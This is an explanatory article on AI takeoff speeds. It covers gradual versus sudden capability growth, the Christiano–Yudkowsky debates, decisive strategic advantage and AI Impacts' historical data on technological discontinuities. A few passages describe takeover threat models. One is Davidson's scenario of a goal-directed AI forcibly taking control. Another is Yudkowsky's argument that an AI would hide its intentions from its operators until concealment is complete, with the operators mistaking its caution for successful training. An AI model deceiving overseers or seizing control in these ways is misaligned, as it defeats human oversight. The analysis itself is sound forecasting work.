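# Whether AI capabilities rise gradually or in jumps, and what a gradual rise means for the distribution of power

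## What gradual and discontinuous progress mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the hypothetical period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from large effects on the world to transformative ones. Some forecasters expect AI abilities to keep rising along the trend of earlier years. Others expect a leap, in which one system far surpasses everything before it. The disagreement matters politically because whoever controlled a system that had leapt far ahead of all others might hold power that no rival, court or government could check.

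People who call progress "gradual" or "sudden" often mean different things. Some mean the size of the step from one system to the next, and others mean how long the whole process takes. They may also be talking about what AI systems can do, or about how the world changes as a result.

### Continuity and speed

Progress is continuous when each new system is only modestly better than the best earlier one on a chosen measure. A discontinuity is a single step equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. Speed is how much the measure rises in a given time, whatever the size of the steps.

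Speed and continuity can vary independently. Suppose that a measure of ability doubles every month and that developers release a new system every week. Each system is only about 17% better than the last, yet after a year the measure has risen about four-thousandfold. Now suppose that a measure rises 2% a year, except for one release that raises it 50%. That jump equals about twenty years of progress at the usual rate, but the overall pace is still slow. For this reason, *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, treats continuity as a matter of how surprising progress is. A fast takeoff may follow a curve that forecasters predicted, and a slow one may include breakthroughs that nobody predicted. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on it is only slightly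 higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski safely.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.) For example, the group counts a 2007 step in a chart of chess program performance as a discontinuity of a bit over five years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the past rate on at least one measure.

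How many years of progress a jump represents depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend, which AI Impacts concedes is a matter of judgement. If a measure reads 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, an analyst who sees a yearly doubling finds nothing unusual in the last reading. One who draws a straight line from the first reading to the fourth sees a rise of about 2.3 points a year, so the final rise of 8 points counts as almost three and a half years of progress.

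### Capability and its effect on the world

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes two kinds of takeoff speed. "Capabilities takeoff speed" is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. "Impact takeoff speed" is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson counts AI's economic effect as significant when it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output.

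Very capable AI systems might arrive within a short time but remain marginal to the economy for decades while regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks gradually ease. Physical capital can also limit their impact. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of physical capital and the level of technology stay fixed. Economic impact can also rise more abruptly than capability if organisations adopt advanced systems with shorter delays than they did crude ones. In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with goals of its own forcibly takes control from humanity, with no warning in output statistics beforehand.

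Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capability and harder to forecast, so he relies mostly on a measure of capability. This is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Alexander reports that Davidson expects this to take about three years, which would be continuous but very fast progress.

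Survey forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about capability or impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares two median answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put such machines to work. Changing how a question is framed can move answers by ten to fifteen years even under one definition, which explains some of the 69-year gap but not all of it. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement among forecasters either. The review notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

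### Three definitions side by side

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning a machine radically more intelligent than people. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out his three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

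Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defines takeoff speed by growth in the world economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

| Definition | Quantity | Slow or gradual case | Fast or sudden case |
|---|---|---|---|
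| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | Order in which world output reaches shorter doubling times | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The first one-year doubling comes with no four-year doubling before it |
| AI Impacts | Years of earlier progress in one step | New systems stay near the earlier trend | One step contains many years of progress |

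Bostrom's categories concern how fast AI capability grows, while Christiano's concern how fast its impact grows. Only AI Impacts' definition is about continuity itself. Because they share vocabulary, some people seem to disagree more than they do. For example, a three-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be "moderate" for Bostrom but could easily count as "slow" for Christiano.

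### Christiano's test in numbers

An economy that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives the following rates.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3%, roughly the recent rate for the world |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So even the "slow" case requires the world economy to grow about six times as fast as it does now for four years. According to Davidson's report, annual world growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and its five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974.

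Christiano meant the test to apply at other scales too, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy doubled in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, and found two, both before 3000 BC. The older one coincides with the beginning of agriculture and rests on sparse records. By this standard, even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff.

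Smooth growth can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff under this test. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives a simple model in which AI can do anything human workers do, and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this more than doubles the total, so the takeoff counts as slow.

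If AI output instead grows tenfold a year and human output grows 3%, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has risen by only about a quarter over the preceding four years, so this is a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though AI output never departed from its trend.

### From Good to Christiano

The idea of a runaway process goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Such an explosion could be continuous, with each generation of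 systems slightly better than the last and arriving after a slightly shorter interval.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed about how fast such a process would be in what became known as the Foom Debate. Yudkowsky argued that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would surpass everyone else. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many contributors and doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

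Bostrom's book came closer to Yudkowsky's position. According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. He gave special importance to "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than the work of others. Grace called the crossover argument for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial in the book, and did not accept it herself.

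Christiano's 2018 post made him the best-known defender of the gradualist side, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in an exchange that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes as "soft takeoff" against "hard takeoff", which are other names for the slow and fast views.

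Christiano says the disagreement is about what the world will look like before powerful AGI exists. In his summary of *Takeoff speeds*, he expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world by the time it arrives. He describes his opponents as picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why the question bears on power

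A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. Whether a lead is large enough depends on how strong the rivals are. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its holder dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the ability to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from attack.

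A small group would need an enormous lead to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A state or a very large company would need a smaller rise. An actor that already commanded 1% of world output, for example, would need a hundredfold rise to match the present total.

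The usual argument that a gradual rise would be safer is that a sudden leap could leave one actor with a system years ahead of any other. If each system is only modestly better than the last, competitors should be close behind, and legislatures and regulators can learn from weak systems before strong ones arrive. Davidson makes a similar argument about speed. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. It also leaves less time to respond to early evidence of danger.

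Davidson attaches the condition "all things equal", which matters a good deal. Progress could be continuous but so fast that a lead of a few months becomes worth as much as a lead of several years is now. Small steps between systems would then do little to protect the leader's rivals. The argument also rests on the assumption that power depends on having the best AI. Power concentration, in which a few people or organisations can make major decisions that others can no longer check, could occur even if several developers had systems of nearly equal ability. For instance, one government might use its systems to replace the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse its orders.

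## Theoretical arguments for and against a continuous rise

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* contains the best-known argument that AI will improve continuously. Christiano reasons from how people usually develop technology and what they will pay for, not from measurements of AI systems, and most of his critics answer in the same way.

### Christiano's argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

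1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of a system than the system itself, so someone will build the worse version first.
2. The worse version is already worth a great deal. An AI that falls a little short of extreme intelligence would still speed up the economy, and strengthen its owner's military, nearly as much.
3. Because the worse version is worth so much, people compete to build it as soon as they can. Their investment fills in the path, so no wide gap remains for one project to leap across.

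Christiano explained the third premise with an example. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world. That developer would have earned enormous profits during those six months. A rival who wanted a military advantage could likewise have bought much of that advantage sooner and for less.

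AI Impacts illustrates the economic argument with an imaginary gun. Suppose existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, the speed of guns may jump, but buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. The group says it doesn't know how well evidence supports this reasoning. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. Steady cost-effectiveness is less reassuring about power than about economics, because a state at war may care more about what a weapon can do than about what it costs.

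The argument also assumes heavy investment beforehand. In his 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano said that surprises like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led. He guessed that the world then spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected the figure to reach trillions, when nobody could get far ahead cheaply. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world spent $1 trillion in a single year after spending $100 billion in all of history before it.

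### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to the second premise. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of humans' effect on the environment. If AI is similar, a system slightly short of general intelligence might be worth almost nothing.

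Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find such changes early. In general, Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying to improve and allows for sudden changes in everything else.

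He also argued that there is a limit to how much the comparison should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, judged in advance, that evolution's different aims would produce a jump like the human one even if intelligence were an ordinary technology. Seeing the jump can multiply the odds that intelligence is special by at most 1/*p*. For someone who starts out 10% confident that intelligence is special, the human case can raise that confidence to at most 18% if *p* is one half, and at most 53% if *p* is one tenth. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often have a low prior probability, so for him *p* would be small.

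In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's answer into two claims. He is 50% confident in the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% confident in the second, that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He calls such estimates very rough.

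Ngo considers three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other species:

- Culture may be of little use to a species without strong general and social skills (40%).
- Evolution may not have selected for it directly, for example because language benefits a speaker only if there are listeners (45%).
- Culture may be too complex for such species to acquire (15%).

Only the explanation from selection fits Christiano's answer well. The other two, which together get 55%, suggest that AI could also improve quickly once certain prerequisites are in place. To show how this might happen, Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how reliably learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *q*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *q*) people before someone gets it wrong. Raising reliability from 90% to 95% therefore doubles how long the skill survives, from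 about 10 people to 20. Survival rises steeply but continuously with *q*, so whether it would look like a jump depends on how fast *q* rises.

A comment on Ngo's post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, says that simple changes very probably existed, since humans evolved somehow. It argues that what matters is whether human developers would miss the equivalent changes in AI, and Ngo thinks they might. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he doubts anyone would have predicted the benefits of cultural learning without seeing an example.

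Ngo's doubts also rest on modern training methods. Developers choose a task and let an automatic process adjust a neural network until it does well, rather than writing its abilities by hand. If they train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as they did with the language model GPT-3, they are in much the same position as evolution, and an important ability could appear as a by-product. Christiano accepts that this happens within individual training runs but denies that it happens to the field as a whole. Ngo replies that the same was true of alignment problems, which many researchers nevertheless expect to become more serious.

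One reader made a similar comparison within our own species, asking Christiano why the mathematician John von Neumann was so much better at technical work than an average person with a brain of about the same size. Christiano said his answer still applied but was weaker, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to language and shared innovations than to individual intelligence, in which case the step from ape to human is weak evidence about a single AI system.

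Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Christiano's answer seems to show that the human case doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't establish that AI will be different. AI will be different only if developers aim at the abilities that matter, which current training methods only partly allow.

### A missing component

General intelligence may need several parts and do little until the last one is in place. The first premise would then fail, because there would be no slightly worse version to build. Yudkowsky imagined adding a capacity for reflection to the perception, memory and store of concepts that chimpanzees already have. AI Impacts discusses a similar idea under the heading "one algorithm". If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in one very valuable step.

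Sorting algorithms show how large such a step could be. A naive method of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² operations, while a good one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million items, that is a trillion operations against about 20 million, so the better method is about 50,000 times faster. When another reader suggested that an improvement of this type might still be to come in AI, Christiano said he knew of no example with significant economic impact, but would change his mind considerably if such cases proved common. The reader replied that they should be rare in problems many people care about, since researchers there have usually already found a nearly optimal method.

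Yudkowsky also gave the example of a system that works only after someone tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks more reliably. Christiano agreed that this would happen to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the forefront of the field, where developers have already made the easy improvements. Finding a missing component would therefore help a laggard catch up much more often than it would help a leader pull ahead.

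But some measures start from zero, so there is no earlier trend to follow. Yudkowsky noted that none of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes flew at a fifth of the speed. AI Impacts calls this "starting high" and replies that any important new ability should also show up on a broader measure that people had already been improving. For example, if AI suddenly gained a trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too. The group also considers a sudden insight less likely because large jumps have been rare in past technology.

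Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 discussions, questioned how much we can learn about AI from how often other inventions caused jumps. In his view, either there is a reachable algorithm that does scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power, or there isn't. The record of other inventions can inform a guess about this, but it doesn't change which is true.

### Thresholds

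AI ability might also rise smoothly while its effects jump. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can suddenly reach the next island. This is another objection to the second premise, since a boat that can go 95% of the way is not 95% as useful as one that can reach the island.

The standard reply to the argument that AI capabilities will jump at a threshold is that people will pay for an expensive system that crosses the threshold early if crossing it is valuable. AI Impacts also doubts that human ability forms a single threshold. People differ widely in skill, and a machine that beats a person at one task will lose to that person at another.

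A more specific worry is that a machine can replace a worker only when it is good enough at every part of the job, by which time it will be far better than the worker at some parts. A car that can drive itself safely in all conditions might already be much better than people at noticing cyclists, so its arrival could suddenly make cycling safer. People can often get such benefits earlier by working alongside machines, as drivers do with computer navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every ability. For instance, a driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

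Some thresholds are unrelated to customer demand. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its intentions from its operators has reason to delay acting on them until it is confident of hiding everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore change its behaviour completely. The reply about investment doesn't address this case, because there is no demand for AI that partly succeeds at deceiving its owners. Its operators might also mistake the earlier caution for a sign that training had worked.

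He made a similar point about self-improvement by comparing it to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. The size of each generation divided by the size of the one before is called the multiplication factor. If the factor is 0.999, a population of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. If AI systems that build better AI systems work like this, a tiny improvement could turn a process that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

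But the comparison leaves out the length of a generation. At a factor of 1.001, the population takes about 693 generations to double. That is very little time in a reactor, but if each generation of AI systems took a month to build, one doubling would take about 58 years. Crossing the threshold would be sudden only if the factor quickly rose well above one or the generations were very short.

Christiano argued that systems will be mediocre at improving AI before they are great at it. He expected that AI would at some point double the whole field's rate of progress, then double it again after perhaps six months, again after three more, and so on. If a system could transform itself within a day, an earlier system should have been able to do the same in a month, years before, and would have set off the process first. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had shown only that mediocre systems come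 before great ones, and that the interval between them could be five years or five days.

Yudkowsky also attacked the third premise. In his view, regulation and bureaucracy prevent weaker AI from earning the profits that are supposed to attract investment. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. Only an AI powerful enough to get around the institutions would avoid this delay, so AI's first big effect on the world might also be its last. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for AI in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors, and that at least one jurisdiction would probably be willing to build them.

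### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that could produce a jump once someone learns to use it. The third premise assumes that competitors use available inputs as soon as they become useful, so it does not hold where there is an overhang.

Searching for a good AI design usually takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running it. Whoever finds the right design may therefore own enough computers to run a great many copies almost at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Easy copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts doesn't see how it could cause one.

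Ngo raises a possibility that this reply doesn't cover. Computing power gets steadily cheaper, and new ideas could either stand in for it or multiply its effect. If an idea adds 10 points of performance however many computers a developer has, it matters less as computing power grows, and progress looks smoother. If the idea instead doubles what each computer achieves, it adds 10 points with 10 units of computing power but 1,000 points with 1,000 units, so the later someone discovers it, the bigger the jump. Ngo's best guess, though very uncertain, is that AI has moved from the first case towards the second, because researchers now rely less on specialised knowledge and more on general methods that use computing power.

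One gradualist in the online debate gave a numerical example of a hard takeoff. In it, researchers are already using 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, but their methods stopped benefiting from more computing power at about 10²⁵, and a new method then brings more than a tenfold speedup. He didn't regard the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a good example of such a method. He also argued that a modest improvement could set off a very rapid scale-up if AGI research had not been using a large part of the world's computing power. He thought this unlikely in the final stage, because developers would already have done most of the feasible scaling.

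Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were prevented from doing so by something other than its ability, and one day changed their minds. Rules and customs can thus cause a jump that the technology alone would not.

### Whether curves are smooth only in hindsight

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that people can always find something that changed smoothly if they choose afterwards what to plot. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. AlphaGo used mostly familiar techniques, but its predecessors' playing strength had not climbed steadily towards its own. He also argued that a precursor can have most of the ingredients of a success but hardly any of its effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has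 a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the digital currency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano proposed several measures that people could agree on in advance. They could track how much computing power a given task requires from year to year, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. For Go, they could plot players' ratings against time and research budgets. Yudkowsky thought the figures on computing power would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

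Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from unusually little practice. In late 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that it might refute Christiano's view outright. Christiano answered that the paper added a few techniques in an area that hadn't been a major focus. He found it plausible that EfficientZero was about four times better than its predecessor MuZero, which he guessed was twice as good as the best system of the year before. How large a fourfold gain seems after a twofold one depends on how much effort had gone into that measure, and the two men judged this differently.

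Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet. Christiano expected annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, to climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little shouldn't claim afterwards that events proved him right. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong. If a dangerous system would follow years of unremarkable growth, growth in those years can't show which of them is right.

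### From a jump in ability to a jump in power

A sudden rise in intelligence wouldn't necessarily bring a sudden rise in power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines a fast takeoff as one that takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, and breaks it down into six conditions.

| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
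| T1 | A superintelligent agent comes into existence |
| T2 | The agent either has the critical knowledge it needs or lacks it |
| T3 | If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly or slowly |
| T4 | It turns knowledge into control over the world quickly or slowly |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and control together make it capable of causing a catastrophe |
| T6 | It misuses that capability quickly, eventually or never |

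Catastrophe follows quickly if the agent exists, has or rapidly gains the knowledge it needs, rapidly gains control and acts at once. Luuk mainly doubts that the agent could gain the knowledge rapidly, because new knowledge of the physical world requires experiments, and a more intelligent agent still has to wait for them to finish.

In Luuk's model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success at each step is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When half the hypotheses are productive, an agent with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds only about 1.7 times as often as one with a *β* of 0.1. This ratio rises toward a limit of nine as productive hypotheses become rarer. In the simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even an agent that always chose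 correctly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where each test took one.

The ceiling on the advantage comes largely from defining intelligence as a probability, *β*, since 0.9 can't be more than nine times 0.1. The model also leaves out ways of getting round the wait for experiments, such as designing quicker ones or thinking of hypotheses that weren't on the list. The argument that experiments take time is sounder, but Luuk accepts that it is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes a good deal of AI research. The six conditions assume that a superintelligent agent already exists, so we can't use them to judge whether AI will reach that level gradually. They are more useful for showing where a sudden gain in ability might not lead to a sudden gain in power. In the digital simulation, for instance,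 compulsory authorisation delays cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in a summary that opens the text he and Christiano published, says Christiano expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research.

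The second lecture dealt with this acceleration. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI systems which design and train their successors "could cause rapid acceleration". He said that mathematical advances made with AI in October had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. He also saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

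Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in the lecture he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier. He based the new estimate on data in which he had low confidence. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In the same interview he said his most obvious mistake as a forecaster had been to expect slower progress.

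He describes the same mechanism he defended in 2021, in which AI takes over more and more of the research and each improvement shortens the wait for the next. In thezvi's paraphrase of the interview, ten years of AI progress could happen in one. If developers released a better system every month that year, each release would add about ten months of progress at the old rate, which is fast but far less than a ten-year jump.

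The forecast for the wider world has changed more. In 2018 Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world first, with output doubling over four years before it ever doubled in one. At about 3% a year, output grows by only 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and caused a one-year doubling soon afterwards, output would not have had time to double over four years first, and the takeoff would count as fast by his test. It could still count as slow if factories, regulation and other bottlenecks held back the economic effects of superintelligence for several years. His present concern is still consistent with his 2018 forecast, which gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. He has kept his account of how AI improves but has less reason to expect a long and visible transformation of the economy before superintelligence.

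The October results in mathematics also complicate his case. Measured by the number of new results, more than ten years of progress in a month would be a very large jump. But the systems behind the results may have improved by an ordinary amount and become good enough for research. That would be a threshold effect of the kind Yudkowsky described, and Christiano now treats it as a warning about machine learning.

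According to thezvi, Christiano wants developers to pause frontier work on better algorithms until security and alignment are ready. By his own 2021 reasoning, such a pause could create a dangerous overhang if computing power keeps accumulating and developers later resume all at once.

### What argument alone can settle

A weaker precursor to an AI system isn't necessarily valuable, and people may not have time to react to it. AI also won't necessarily cross a capability threshold suddenly, because it may approach the threshold slowly and competitors may reach it together.

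The theoretical arguments don't provide numerical estimates. Christiano's premises imply that worse systems will come before better ones, but not whether the interval between them will be years or days. Estimating the interval requires knowing how quickly investment is growing, how long each generation of AI takes to build, and how much more useful new ideas become with extra computing power. The history of earlier technologies can suggest how common large jumps are, and measurements of current systems can show whether one has already happened. Neither can rule out an undiscovered component or reveal an ability that an AI has reason to hide.

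## How often past technologies advanced in jumps

If earlier technologies rarely leapt ahead of their trends, anyone who predicts a leap in AI needs a strong reason to think AI is different. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives, computer chess and other technologies to find out how often such leaps happened.

### How the researchers measured a jump

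The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of steep graphs and offered rewards for good examples. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* puts these rewards at $50 to $500. They then looked for measures with historical data, such as how much cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, although one summary of the results also gives 37.

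For each new record, they estimated how fast the measure had been rising and how long it would have taken to rise that far at the old rate. They then subtracted the time since the previous record:

size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Rick Korzekwa (2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge broke the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate. The bridge came two years after the previous record, so it was a jump of about 130 years ahead of the earlier trend.

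The researchers counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large one if it equalled at least a hundred. They usually assumed that earlier progress followed a straight line or an exponential curve, and used their judgement to choose which one and over what period. Many historical records are sparse or erratic, so they also judged which jumps were clear breaks from an established trend, and called those "robust".

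### The telegraph cable of 1858

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. That year, the first working transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message, which is about 25 words and would have taken around four hours at that rate. It counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier pace.

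The result depends on the length of the message. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that, at about six words an hour, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump also disappears on a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no jump of more than ten years on this measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts later warned that the page contained errors, but thought the conclusion would probably still hold.

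The first cable didn't last long enough to change much. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the weak signals and destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. A lasting cable, which did affect markets, came only in 1866. It was so much faster than the first that it counts as another jump, of 1,335 years.

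### Ten large jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years. The researchers counted 88 jumps in total, which came from 63 events. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
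| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
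| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, five caused smaller robust jumps. The remaining 48 departed from earlier trends, but those trends were too unclear to make the departures very surprising.

On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, and these jumps made up 14% of its total progress. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common. She expected the data to contain many small errors, but she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

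Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The researchers had only two years of earlier results for that contest.

### What the jumps had in common

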